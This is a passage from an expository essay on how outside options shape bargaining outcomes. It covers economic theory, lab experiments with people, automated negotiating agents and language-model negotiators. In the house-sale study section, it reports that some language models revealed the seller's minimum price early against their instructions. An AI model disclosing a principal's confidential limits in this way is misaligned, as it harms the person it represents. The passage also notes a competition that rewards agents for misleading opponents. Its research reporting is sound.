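Another complication arises when the alternative is a person with their own interests. Suppose a second buyer would pay up to $600 for the laptop. According to the outside option principle, the first buyer should still pay $750, because the owner would get less from the second. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two such buyers. They confirm the principle for very patient players whose strategies depend only on the current situation. If strategies can also depend on the history of the talks,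 the seller can get any price from $750 up to the first buyer's full value of $1,000. The laptop might also go to the buyer who values it less, or sell only after a costly delay.

An outside option can even hurt the party that has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* considers a seller who does not know how much the buyer values the good. A buyer with a low valuation can reveal it by responding slowly, since she loses less by waiting than a buyer with a high valuation would. But if the seller can stop bargaining and sell on the open market, he may not wait long enough to learn anything from the delay. Buyers with high valuations can then more easily pass for buyers with low ones, so they no longer always accept his offer at once, and he ends up with less.

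### Time-outs and exit buttons

Judging from these models, the rules of an automated marketplace may matter as much as the alternatives. The following is inferred from the theory, not from experiments with software agents.

When the number of rounds is limited, even a low-value alternative affects the price. Suppose the buyer has the $100 alternative and the marketplace closes the talks after six rounds, as the *PieArena* benchmark does. If the owner's agent makes the last offer, it can ask for just under $900, because refusing would leave the buyer with $100. If the buyer's agent makes the last offer, it can propose just over $500. The average of the two is $700, the split-the-difference price. With no limit and a voluntary exit, the same alternative would have left the price at $750.

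A time-out at an unpredictable moment has the same effect as a chance breakdown. Automated talks are so short that impatience hardly matters, and even a small technical risk can outweigh it. If a session has a one-in-a-thousand chance per hour of failing permanently, and both people discount at 2% a month, the buyer's $100 alternative counts as $97 and the price is about $701. But the failure has to be final. If the marketplace lets the same two agents open a new session a minute later, the time-out is only a short delay, and the alternative loses most of its effect.

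In a marketplace where sessions never fail and agents can bargain for as long as they like, an exit button does not make a $100 alternative any more useful if the buyer's agent can press it only after refusing an offer. If the agent can also press it as soon as the other side refuses its offer, the marketplace resembles the telephone market, and whoever opens the bargaining may be able to make a final offer.

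An agent's instructions may not distinguish a forced ending from a voluntary exit. The prompt "if there is no deal, your principal gains $100" fits both, but the theory gives a price of $700 for one and $750 for the other.

Fees can have a larger effect than either. If the marketplace charges for each round, delay costs a fixed amount instead of a share of the surplus. In that version of Rubinstein's game, the side with the lower fee gets almost all of the surplus. If a round costs the buyer one cent and the owner two, the price is $500 when the buyer's agent opens and $500.01 when the owner's does. Few owners would accept that because of a one-cent difference in fees, so the result is more a warning about the model than a forecast. With equal fees, the game has many equilibria, and if the fees are small, some of them involve delay.

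Very fast bargaining creates another problem for the theory. If prices come in whole cents and the discount factor δ is close enough to 1, Rubinstein's game no longer has a single solution, and any division of the surplus can be an equilibrium. This happens when δ is above 0.99 for a surplus of $1, and above 0.99998 for $500. If two agents exchange an offer every minute for people who discount at 2% a month, δ is well above both figures. Binmore and colleagues did not think this mattered much in practice, because they judged that bargainers usually draw finer distinctions between sums of money than between degrees of patience. That is plausible for people, but a program can calculate a discount factor to ten decimal places even when it must quote prices in whole cents.

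## Do people bargain as the theory predicts?

People get better deals when their fallback improves, but usually by less than the Nash formula predicts. In the closest tests of the formula, the measured effect ranges from about a quarter of the predicted size to nearly all of it. The effect depends on the bargaining rules and on whether an equal split would leave one person worse off than no deal.

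### How far the deal moves

*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) defines the combined effect as the amount a party gains when its own fallback rises by a dollar plus the amount it loses when the other side's fallback rises by a dollar. For equally skilled parties, the formula puts both amounts at 50 cents, so the combined effect should be $1.

Differences in bargaining skill cannot explain a combined effect below 1, because for a party with bargaining weight a the two amounts are 1 − a and a, which still add up to 1. Risk aversion does not explain it either, because two standard models of it give a combined effect of at least 1 under Nash's rule.

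Anbarci and Feltovich first measured the effect in an experiment published in 2013. Pairs of participants divided a sum of money, and in each round a random draw gave each person a fallback worth between 5% and 45% of it. Everyone knew the sum and both fallbacks. Some pairs played the Nash demand game, in which each person names one demand without seeing the other's. If the two demands fit within the sum, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their fallbacks. The combined effect was about 0.4 in this game and about 0.6 among other pairs, who could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. The response stayed weak in the late rounds and when the stakes changed moderately.

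People may not take a fallback seriously if a computer assigns it at random. In the 2017 paper, 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen therefore had to earn theirs. They spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers, and each correct string added 15p to their fallback. Some people got shorter strings than others, so the fallbacks usually differed. Participants then bargained in pairs over £10, either by making one demand each or by exchanging proposals freely for two minutes. In just under a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have paid that person less than their fallback.

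The combined effects in the deals they reached were:

| | One demand each | Free proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above half the sum | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One fallback above half the sum | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Only the effect of 0.87 is statistically compatible with the predicted value of 1. In the laptop case, the formula predicts that an alternative worth $100 to the buyer lowers the price by $50. If a bargainer's own fallback and the other side's matter equally, the price would fall by $34 with an effect of 0.68 and by about $13 with an effect of 0.25.

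The averages suggest the same. Under free bargaining, the better fallback was worth £1.71 more than the other person's on average. If both people had gained equally from the deal, the person with the better fallback would also have received £1.71 more, but the actual difference was £1.21. When each person made a single demand, the better fallback was worth £1.80 more, but the people who had it received only 67p more from their deals.

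The rules matter because someone who gets only one demand and asks for too much loses the deal. In the demand game, 38% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 20% of those who bargained freely. Half the money is a fairly safe guess at what the other person will ask for, so a person might ask for half even while believing that whoever has the better fallback deserves more.

### The pull of an equal split

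When neither fallback was above £5, 54% of the deals in the demand game and 42% of those in free bargaining were exact equal splits. When one fallback was above £5, these figures fell to 5% and 8%. Fallbacks also had a larger effect on the deals in that case, as one would expect if equal division had been limiting their effect.

The measured effects lie between the two predictions from the outside-option debate. Under split-the-difference, the combined effect is always 1. Under deal-me-out, it is 0 as long as both people prefer an equal split to their fallbacks, and 1 when one of them prefers the fallback. However, the usual strategic argument for deal-me-out does not apply here, because both people received their fallbacks if time ran out or their demands clashed. A more natural explanation is that people followed a norm of dividing the money equally unless that would leave someone worse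 off than their fallback. The same norm also fitted the 1989 outside-option test.

Evidence also suggests that people are especially drawn to exactly equal splits. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an experiment in which Güth and colleagues used ultimatum games, where one person proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Proposers could demand either 85% of the money or a smaller share, which was 45%, 50% or 55% depending on the treatment. They demanded 85% much less often when the alternative was 50% than when it was 45% or 55%. If they had merely disliked large inequalities, a shift of five percentage points in either direction should have made little difference.

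The reason equality attracts people is less clear. They may think an equal split is fair, or they may choose it because it stands out and they expect the other person to choose it too. Anbarci and Feltovich leave both explanations open. The second fits the demand game particularly well, since players in that game have to guess each other's demands.

The norm can override a fallback altogether. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, one person in each pair could get roughly 80% of the money without any agreement, yet many pairs still split it equally. These participants bargained face to face and had to sign a record of their agreement together, so embarrassment may have influenced them. When bargainers are anonymous, their response to the fallback is usually closer to the theory. It was about three-quarters of the predicted size in a variant of the demand game that Fischer and colleagues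 tested in 2007, and between 48% and 88% in Kahn and Murnighan's experiment, depending on the measure.

Earning a fallback, rather than being assigned one at random, seems to make little difference to how people bargain. The 2017 experiment could not test this because every participant earned theirs. Feltovich later compared the two kinds of fallback directly and found that people responded slightly more to earned ones.

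In a real sale, the equal split may not be obvious. The participants in Aberdeen saw £10 and knew that half of it was £5. The laptop's buyer and owner would have to know both walk-away prices to find the midpoint of $750. If they know only the owner's asking price of $900 and the buyer's first offer of $600, they might split that difference instead. They would still settle on $750, but only by luck, since different opening prices could have led them to a different figure.

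### What each side knows

Knowing the other side's payoffs can change the deal even if the fallbacks stay the same. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) had pairs of people bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they could not agree, neither won anything.

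Nash's solution gives each player 50 tickets, whatever the prizes, because scale invariance lets us set each player's utility to 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Players' attitudes to risk cannot matter either, since each player ends up with the prize or nothing and can only want a better chance of winning.

When neither player knew the other's prize, the deals did cluster around 50 tickets each. When the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes, many deals moved towards 80 tickets for that player and 20 for the other, which gives both expected winnings of $4. Roth and Malouf had found a similar shift in 1979 when both players knew both prizes. In these games, knowing both prizes gave people another way to divide equally.

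Anbarci and Feltovich's participants knew both fallbacks, so ignorance cannot explain their weak responses. Outside the laboratory, ignorance could weaken the response further. If the owner has a $600 offer from someone else but the buyer doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it, she has no reason to raise her first offer. The owner can still refuse anything below $600, but Van Damme and Lang's result on private fallbacks suggests that he cannot count on getting more than $600.

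Kim, Pinkley and Fragale (2005), in *Power Dynamics in Negotiation*, draw a related distinction between a negotiator's potential power, their perceived power, the tactics they use and the power they realise in the end. An experimenter who improves a fallback changes potential power directly, but the deal may not change much if the negotiators don't notice the improvement or make poor use of it.

### When a weak alternative is worse than none

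Psychologists who study BATNAs usually compare people with good, poor or no alternatives, and do not measure how much the deal changes with each extra dollar an alternative is worth. Research on unequal alternatives grew in the 1990s with work such as *The Impact of Alternatives to Settlement in Dyadic Negotiation* (Pinkley, Neale and Bennett, 1994). The basic finding is that negotiators with a BATNA get more for themselves, and a larger share of what the pair earns, than negotiators without one (summarised in Brett, Pinkley and Jackofsky, *Alternatives to having a batna in dyadic negotiation*).

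Brett and colleagues then tested whether a BATNA, a specific goal and self-efficacy (a person's confidence in being able to do the task) improved individual outcomes, separately and together. Six of the eight combinations did. Only four of the eight could include a BATNA, so at least two combinations improved outcomes without one. Some of what people gain from a BATNA may therefore come from aiming higher, which they could do without one.

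Kim and Fragale (2005), in *Choosing the path to bargaining power*, found that when the zone of possible agreement was small, having the better BATNA had a stronger effect on who got what than contributing more to the relationship. When the zone was large, contributions had the stronger effect.

The first half of this result is easy to reconcile with the Nash formula, because the $50 that the buyer gains from a $100 alternative is a tenth of a $500 surplus but a quarter of a $200 one. The second half is harder to reconcile, because people seem to think that contributing more to the total should earn a larger share. Under the formula, the parties split whatever is added to the total in the same way no matter who contributed it.

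Schaerer, Swaab and Galinsky (2015) report a result in *Anchors weigh more than power* that is harder to reconcile with the usual advice. They asked 101 people whether they would rather negotiate a job offer with an unattractive alternative or with none, and 92% preferred the alternative. This choice follows the theory, since a party can always ignore a bad alternative, but people may not be able to ignore one in practice.

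In one experiment, 288 online participants imagined selling a used CD to a buyer who had asked them to name a price. In another, 185 participants imagined naming a salary for a job, after reading that comparable jobs paid between $30,000 and $80,000, with an average of $60,000. Their first offers depended on whether they had another offer:

| Other offer | Average first offer for the CD | Average first offer for the salary |
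|---|---|---|
| None | $7.61 | $59,610 |
| Weak ($2 or $40,000) | $4.57 | $54,705 |
| Strong ($8 or $70,000) | $11.02 | $74,633 |

People with a weak alternative felt more powerful than people with none, but asked for less. Schaerer and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they already have in mind.

A first offer may differ from the final deal, and someone who hears that another buyer will pay $2 for a CD may reasonably conclude that it isn't worth much. The next experiment addressed both problems by having French students bargain face to face over a Starbucks mug and admitting only those who had correctly looked up its shop price of €8.90 a few days earlier. The sellers had either a weak alternative or none. The analysis included 42 of the 50 pairs. Schaerer and colleagues report that sellers with no alternative made higher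 first offers and got better deals than those with a weak one, and that the first offers accounted for the difference in deals.

The disadvantage disappeared when the other side had a strong alternative or when negotiators focused on a different anchor. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Negotiating with Nothing Holds Surprise Benefits*, sellers who focused on their ideal price asked for more and earned more than those who focused on a weak alternative, but still earned less than sellers with no alternative.

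For the laptop's owner, the repair shop's bid of $450 is this kind of weak alternative. In theory it is harmless, but if it leads him to open at $700 instead of $900, he could lose more money than an hour of haggling would recover. He would do better to think about the $1,000 the laptop might be worth to someone else.

Anchoring is a poor explanation for the weak responses in the Aberdeen experiment, and equal division is a better one. Raising the other offer for the CD from $2 to $8 raised the average asking price by $6.45, which is more than a dollar for each extra dollar offered. For the salary, the increase was 66 cents per dollar. Both exceed the formula's 50 cents, so an anchor appears to strengthen people's response to their own fallback, at least in their opening offers. The CD sellers also had no known total to divide, so there was no obvious equal split to moderate their demands.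 Anchoring does explain why moving from no alternative to a weak one can have the opposite effect from the one the theory predicts.

*The Psychology of Negotiation Alternatives*, a review of this research, also treats leverage as only part of the explanation. Besides serving as reference points, alternatives affect how confident people feel, how sensitive they are to social pressure and what they signal to the other side. These effects are unlikely to add up to exactly 50 cents on the dollar.

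### People facing a language model

If concern for fairness keeps people from using a strong position, they might use it more freely against a machine. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested this in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* They had 78 students in Osaka bargain over 100 points, some with one another and some with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI.

The first player proposed a division. If the second player refused it, the second player made a counterproposal, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final proposal. Each refusal cut the value of a point to 60% of its previous value for the first player and to 40% for the second. If the second player refused the final proposal, both got nothing, so the fallback was always zero. The first player's advantage therefore came from moving first and losing less from each delay.

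Backward reasoning shows how large that advantage should be. At the last stage, the first player can ask for practically all 100 points, since the second player would get nothing by refusing. At the second stage, the second player must therefore offer 60 points and can keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 at the first stage, so the first player needs to offer only 16 then.

Each of the three treatments had 26 students, and each student played ten rounds. In the first, students played one another. In the second, they played the model, and its points were worth nothing to anyone. In the third, the model's points could count towards another student's pay.

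| | Another student | Model, no one benefits | Model, a student may benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first offer by students | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 first offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Students' acceptance of first offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

The students exploited their position slightly more against the model than against another student. An equal split would be 50 points and the theoretical offer is 16. Students went about 24% of the way from the equal split to the theoretical offer against another student, and 35% against the model. After losses from delay, students who moved first took 62% of the pair's points against the model and 58% against another student.

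As responders, participants were about as willing to accept a low offer from the model as from a person. But in the last five rounds, they rejected low offers from people more often than similar offers from the model. They also reported less anger and disappointment after playing against the model, so they may have seen less point in punishing it.

Making another student a possible beneficiary did not raise the average first offer, but it nearly eliminated rejections of low offers. Self-interest probably does not explain this, because a student's own points counted towards their pay only half the time in this treatment, so refusing an offer lost them less pay on average. However, students had to infer that the model's points might go to someone else, since the instructions stated only that a student's own pay might depend on a model's earnings. Many later reported that the rule had not strongly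 affected their decisions.

In most commercial uses, an agent's gains do go to someone. If the laptop's owner sends an agent to bargain with a human buyer, these results suggest that the buyer may open a little lower than she would with the owner himself. Reminding her that the agent represents a person might make her more willing to accept an unequal price, though it might not improve her first offer. These are cautious extrapolations from results in which students divided points with a partner who had no outside alternative.

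The model did not play as the theory predicts either. It opened with an offer of 40 points in 253 of its 260 games as first player. In the treatment where no one benefited from its points, it rejected 20 first offers from students, and each time it made a counteroffer that would have given it less than the offer it had rejected.

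## How does a fallback steer concessions, offer by offer?

Programmed negotiators, unlike the language model in the Osaka experiment, usually accept any offer worth at least as much to them as the counteroffer they are about to send. They calculate each counteroffer with a formula that uses the fallback as an input. In one family of formulas, the fallback helps determine which side must concede next. In another, it sets the price at which a negotiator stops conceding.

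### Who concedes next

Much early research on groups of programs assumed that the programs shared a goal, according to the research foundation IFAAMAS (2026). Programs with a common goal hardly need a fallback. *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation* (Rosenschein and Zlotkin, 1994) considered programs that may compete as well as cooperate. Such programs can fail to agree, and the outcome is then the conflict deal, which for the laptop is no sale.

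In the monotonic concession protocol, both agents propose a deal at the same time in each round. After the first round, each agent either repeats its last proposal or makes one that is better for the other side. They reach a deal when one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other asked for. If both repeat their proposals in the same round, they get the conflict deal.

The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. For that, agents can use a rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930. Each agent's willingness to risk conflict is

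(own offer − other's offer) / (own offer − fallback),

with all three measured in the agent's own payoff. The top line is what the agent would lose by giving in, and the bottom line is what it would lose if the talks failed. The agent with the lower figure concedes. If the figures are equal, both do.

Suppose the buyer's agent offers $600 and the owner's agent asks $900. The buyer would gain $400 at $600 and $100 at $900, so with no alternative her figure is (400 − 100)/400 = 0.75. The owner's is (900 − 600)/(900 − 500), which is also 0.75. Now give the buyer a fallback worth $50. Her figure rises to 300/350 = 0.857 while his stays the same, so his agent has to concede.

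Dias and Vetschera (2019) explain in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining* that these figures are also probabilities. The owner's agent can take $600 now or insist on $900 and risk losing the sale. At a 75% risk the two choices are equally good, because a 25% chance of gaining $400 is worth the same as a certain gain of $100. The side that can tolerate more risk keeps its offer.

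An agent that has to concede gives up just enough to make the other side concede next. Here the owner's agent drops to just under $850. The buyer's agent then adds a dollar or two, and they both edge towards $725. Without the buyer's $50 fallback, they would have met at $750. The fallback therefore lowers the price by $25, as the Nash formula predicts.

This is no coincidence. Let u and v be the buyer's and the owner's gains over their fallbacks, b the buyer's offer and s the owner's ask. The owner's figure is then 1 − v(b)/v(s) and the buyer's is 1 − u(s)/u(b). Multiplying out, the owner's figure is the lower one exactly when

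u(s)v(s) < u(b)v(b).

The agent whose proposal has the smaller product of gains must therefore concede by making a proposal with a larger product. In the example, the product is 20,000 at $900 and 35,000 at $600. Concessions keep raising the product until the agents reach the deal with the largest one, which is the Nash solution. If neither side likes risk, the product has only one peak. Otherwise, Dias and Vetschera warn, agents that consider only small concessions can get stuck on a lower peak.

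They also find a gap in the reasoning behind the rule. In that reasoning, each agent worries that the other will walk out, but neither has a reason to leave if the fallback is fixed and worse than every offer on the table. In their version, a party quits only when a better outside option turns up during the talks. Each party also expects a compromise between the two current offers, and its confidence is the weight it puts on its own offer when predicting that compromise. If the parties dislike risk, this process leads to the weighted Nash solution, and the confidence levels affect the result only through their ratio. If the owner's agent is twice as confident as the buyer's, and the buyer has no fallback, the owner's bargaining weight is two-thirds and the price is $833.

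### Conceding by the clock

To apply Zeuthen's rule, an agent has to know the other side's payoffs and fallback. In *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) wanted a method for agents that know neither. Their model case was how the telephone company BT prepared quotes for customers' networks. Agents for departments and outside suppliers bargained over price, timing and quality.

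Their simplest tactics need only a range of acceptable prices and a deadline, T. At time t, a seller's agent asks for

max − α(t)(max − min), where α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β).

Here max is the top of the range and min is the seller's reservation value. The constant κ sets the opening ask, which is max if κ is zero, and β sets the shape of the curve. Since α reaches 1 at the deadline, the curve always ends at the reservation value. A buyer's agent uses the same formula in reverse, raising its offer to the most it may pay.

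Faratin and colleagues call agents with β below 1 "Boulware" and those with β above 1 "Conceder". The owner's agent might open at $900 with a reservation value of $500:

| Time used | Late conceder (β = 0.2) | Steady conceder (β = 1) | Early conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| 25% | $900 | $800 | $597 |
| 50% | $888 | $700 | $552 |
| 75% | $805 | $600 | $522 |
| 90% | $664 | $540 | $508 |
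| 100% | $500 | $500 | $500 |

If keeping the laptop were worth $600, the ask at any moment would be higher by α(t) times $100. Halfway through the talks, the increase is $3 for the late conceder, $50 for the steady one and $87 for the early one. A late conceder's fallback barely affects its offers until near the end.

What happens to the deal depends on both curves. Let the buyer's agent open at $600 and climb to $1,000 by the same deadline, and let the agents settle where their offers cross. The formula then gives these prices:

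| Owner's agent | Buyer's agent | Price if keeping is worth $500 | Price if it is worth $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Same shape | $750 | $771 |
| Late conceder | Early conceder | $900 | $900 |
| Early conceder | Late conceder | $600 | $630 |

As in the weighted Nash formula, the weaker bargainer depends more on its fallback. But even when the agents are evenly matched, the extra $100 brings the owner only $21, less than half of what Nash's solution would give him. This is because only the far end of the curve has moved, while the opening ask is still $900. An agent can therefore respect its reservation value and still make poor use of a good fallback. If the deployer also raises the opening ask by $100, the price becomes $800 and the owner gets the full $50.

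Faratin and colleagues tested their tactics against one another in simulated price talks between one buyer and one seller. With long deadlines, steady conceders earned more than late conceders, although the researchers had expected the late conceders to earn the most. The late conceders earned less because they made good deals but far fewer of them. A profitable price always existed in these simulations, so every failure wasted a surplus. The late conceders were also extreme, hardly changing their offers for most of the talks, and less rigid versions were more successful.

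The simulations included a benchmark in which both agents declare their true reservation values and split the difference ($750 for the laptop). On average, steady conceders earned more than this benchmark and early conceders did worst. When each message reduced the agents' payoffs, early conceders overtook late conceders, which used the most messages.

### Reading a reservation value from offers

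If an agent's concession curve ends at its reservation value, the other side can sometimes work out that value from the early offers. Suppose the owner's agent opens at $900, asks $875 after a quarter of the time and $800 at halfway. Its total concession quadrupled from $25 to $100 while the elapsed time doubled. If the agent is following the formula, the concession will quadruple again to $400 by the deadline, which puts the reservation value at $500.

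This works badly when the owner's agent concedes late. For β = 0.2, the exact asks are $895.90 after 40% of the time and $887.50 at halfway. If the agent quotes whole dollars, the buyer's agent will see $896 and then either $888 or $887, depending on how the second ask is rounded. Fitting the curve to $896 and $888 gives a reservation value of $536, while fitting it to $896 and $887 gives $394. If the owner's agent isn't using the formula, an ask of $888 shows only that the owner would probably sell at that price.

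The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has matched programs from different research teams against each other since 2010 and introduced private reservation values in 2012. In 2024, its Automated Negotiation League gave each agent both sides' utility functions and hid only the opponent's reservation value. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21 teams entered. The agents took turns making offers, with a deadline of between 10 and 10,000 rounds, and each received its reservation value if they failed to agree.

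Entrants tried several ways of estimating the hidden number. Some fitted curves to the opponent's offers, as in the example above. Others used Bayesian learning, which starts with a range of possible values and shifts probability towards those that best explain each new offer, and one used a neural network. ANAC (2024) published scores for the ten finalists, including these four:

| Agent | Method | Individual advantage | Nash optimality |
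|---|---|---|---|
| Shochan (1st) | Adapts to the type of scenario | 0.4051 | 0.8847 |
| AgentRenting2024 (3rd) | Neural network | 0.3939 | 0.8654 |
| NayesianNice (7th) | Bayesian learning | 0.3328 | 0.8782 |
| CARCAgent (8th) | Curve fitting and regression | 0.3130 | 0.8809 |

The table doesn't show which method estimates best, because the agents also differed in how they made and accepted offers. CARCAgent came second for closeness to the Nash solution but only eighth for its own gains, so it reached balanced deals more reliably than profitable ones. Most entrants waited until the last moment to act. Delay carried no penalty, and an agent that refuses to concede gives its opponent little to extrapolate from. When concessions were worth more to the opponent, however, Shochan conceded as time passed instead of waiting for the end.

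The 2026 league hid the opponent's utility function as well and rewarded deception. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the two agents shared an extra point according to how well each had worked out the other's preferences, so an agent gained by misleading its opponent. The rest of an agent's score was

(utility of the deal − reservation value) / (highest possible utility − reservation value).

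If $1,000 is the best price the owner could get, selling at $750 with a $500 reservation value scores 0.5. Selling at $800 with a $600 reservation value also scores 0.5, although the owner gets $50 more. In the laptop case, this part of the score is the owner's bargaining weight. The league therefore provides evidence about how well programs bargain from a given fallback, but very little about how much a better fallback is worth.

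The scores are also hard to compare between tournaments. ANAC's *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) records a May practice round with five competitors, in which a late-conceding baseline scored 5,075, the league's default agent 4,862 and a steady conceder 4,839. Each took part in 280 negotiations, and individual results varied so much that chance could easily explain these gaps. The same default agent came last of 40 on the season's closing leaderboard with 1,245, while the leader, ChangAgent, had 5,154, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). The default agent's score probably fell because it faced different opponents in different scenarios.

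### When the fallback moves during the talks

In the 2025 league, agents instead negotiated with several opponents in sequence, and their reward depended on the combination of deals. An agent that fails to reach a deal with one opponent can still negotiate with the remaining ones, so its fallback changes from one negotiation to the next. ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) lists two joint winners: RUFL from Rutgers University, which qualified with a score of 1,951, and SAC Agent from the University of Tehran, which qualified with 2,091.

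Suppose the laptop's owner will meet three buyers in turn and can't return to an earlier one. The price each buyer will agree to is equally likely to be anything from $500 to $900. With the third buyer, the owner's reservation value is $500, since he would otherwise keep the laptop. He can expect $700 on average from that buyer, so $700 is his reservation value with the second. Half the time the second buyer will pay more than that, $800 on average, and half the time the owner will go on to the third. If he turns down the first buyer, he can therefore expect $750 on average, so he should refuse anything less from the first.

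Rival buyers can also bargain at the same time or turn up unexpectedly. Li, Giampapa and Sycara (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation Decisions with Uncertain Dynamic Outside Options*, modelled both possibilities and examined how they affect the reservation price. The basic calculation is an expected value that the agent updates whenever it learns something. Suppose there is a 40% chance that one rival will appear, with a bid equally likely to be anywhere from $500 to $900. That bid would be worth $200 more than keeping the laptop on average, so the chance of it adds $80 to the reservation value. A steady conceder that opened at $900 would then adjust its ask as follows:

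| What the owner's agent knows halfway through | Reservation value | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will come | $500 | $700 |
| A rival may come (40% chance) | $580 | $740 |
| A rival has made a firm bid of $700 | $700 | $800 |

In experiments by Li and colleagues, a negotiator did significantly better when it took outside options into account. Its average results improved further when it considered both the rival talks already under way and those that might start later.

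Recalculating can require an agent to raise its ask, in this case from $740 to $800, which the monotonic concession protocol forbids. If the owner's agent has already come down to $680 when the $700 bid arrives, the first buyer can still accept $680, and the owner gets $20 less than the new bid. The league's protocol avoids this because each new offer replaces the last one.

Faratin and colleagues proposed a cruder adjustment, in which rival talks slow the agent's concessions but don't change its reservation value. An agent bargaining with three buyers gives itself three times as long as it would with one, if all the exchanges have gone on equally long. The agent doesn't need to forecast what the rivals will bid. However, the owner's agent could eventually sell for $510 while another buyer's $700 bid was still open.

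The other side's alternatives can also change. *Dynamic Outside Options and Optimal Negotiation Strategies* (*American Economic Review*) analyses a party that commits to a negotiating strategy while its counterpart's outside option varies over time. When the counterpart is tempted to leave, the committed party does best by gradually promising it a larger share and more time to explore the alternative. The owner's agent would thus lower its ask and extend its deadline as the buyer found better laptops elsewhere, whereas an agent that concedes based only on elapsed time would not respond to those alternatives.

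## Do language-model agents use their fallback well?

A programmed negotiator cannot overlook its fallback, but a language model reads it in a prompt among many other instructions and may give it too little weight. An agent that uses its fallback well refuses any deal worse than the fallback and gets a better deal when the fallback improves. Recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never accept a price beyond a limit stated in their prompt. There is much less evidence that language models use a better fallback to get a better price.

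### A house sale with strong and weak parties

In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), language models bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller could accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000, so an even split of the $10,000 surplus meant a price of $230,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 talks. People who had bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment settled at a median of $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini each had a median of $225,000, a price that gives the seller none of the surplus. The median was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

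The researchers then rewrote the prompts to create six balances of power. A strong seller had a house in high demand, a serious prospective buyer and no need to hurry, while a weak seller wanted to sell at any cost during a recession. A strong buyer was an investor with several similar houses to choose from. A weak buyer had young children, an apartment and no other leads. These were the median prices when the prompts also described the house and listed recent sales nearby:

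| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |
| Both strong | $230,000 | $233,800 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Both weak | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |

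GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 every time. o4-mini's prices moved in the wrong direction. Its sellers got $8,700 more from a weak position than from a strong one, and its buyers in a strong position paid the most they could. GPT-4.1-mini came closest to a sensible response. Its buyers paid $3,800 less from a strong position than from a weak one, but the seller's position made no difference. Without details of the house and neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios.

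The wording of the prompts may have mattered more than the bargaining power they described. GPT-4.1-mini's median was at least $5,000 higher than in the ordinary talks in every scenario, including those that should have favoured the buyer.

However, it is not obvious that the prices should have changed, because Shah and colleagues rewrote the alternatives but left both walk-away prices the same. A seller with a serious second buyer might sensibly refuse anything below, say, $229,000, yet the prompt still gave $225,000 as the minimum. If the two walk-away prices define the disagreement point, Nash's formula gives $230,000 in all six scenarios. Deal-me-out gives the same price unless someone's alternative is worth more than $5,000 to them, and the prompts put no dollar value on any alternative. There would therefore have been good reason to settle at $230,000 every time. Prices at the very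 edge of the zone, or prices that rise when the seller's position weakens, are harder to justify.

The scenarios also gave every party with good alternatives plenty of time and put every party with poor ones in a hurry. Even if the prices had moved as expected, the experiment could not have shown whether the models were responding to the alternatives or to the time pressure.

The prompts may also explain why $225,000 came up so often. In the power scenarios, they set the buyer's target price at $225,000, which was also the seller's minimum. If the buyer's agent aims for its target and the seller's agent accepts anything that meets its minimum, they will agree on $225,000, whatever their prompts say about other houses or other buyers. The target may have worked as an anchor, as weak alternatives did for the people Schaerer and colleagues studied. Some models also weakened the seller's position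 by revealing its minimum early, against their instructions.

### When bargaining power is a number

Models may respond better when their bargaining power is given as a number that both sides know. A prediction of what a good bargainer would do helps in judging this. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2024) compared language models' bargaining with what economic theory predicts for fully rational agents, rather than with human behaviour. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, took the same approach to a supply contract, running 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

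In their game, a retailer and a supplier have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier $30, and the retailer sells it for $60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. If they don't agree, both get nothing. Each round of delay also reduces what each side gets from a deal, at a rate that both agents know for both sides.

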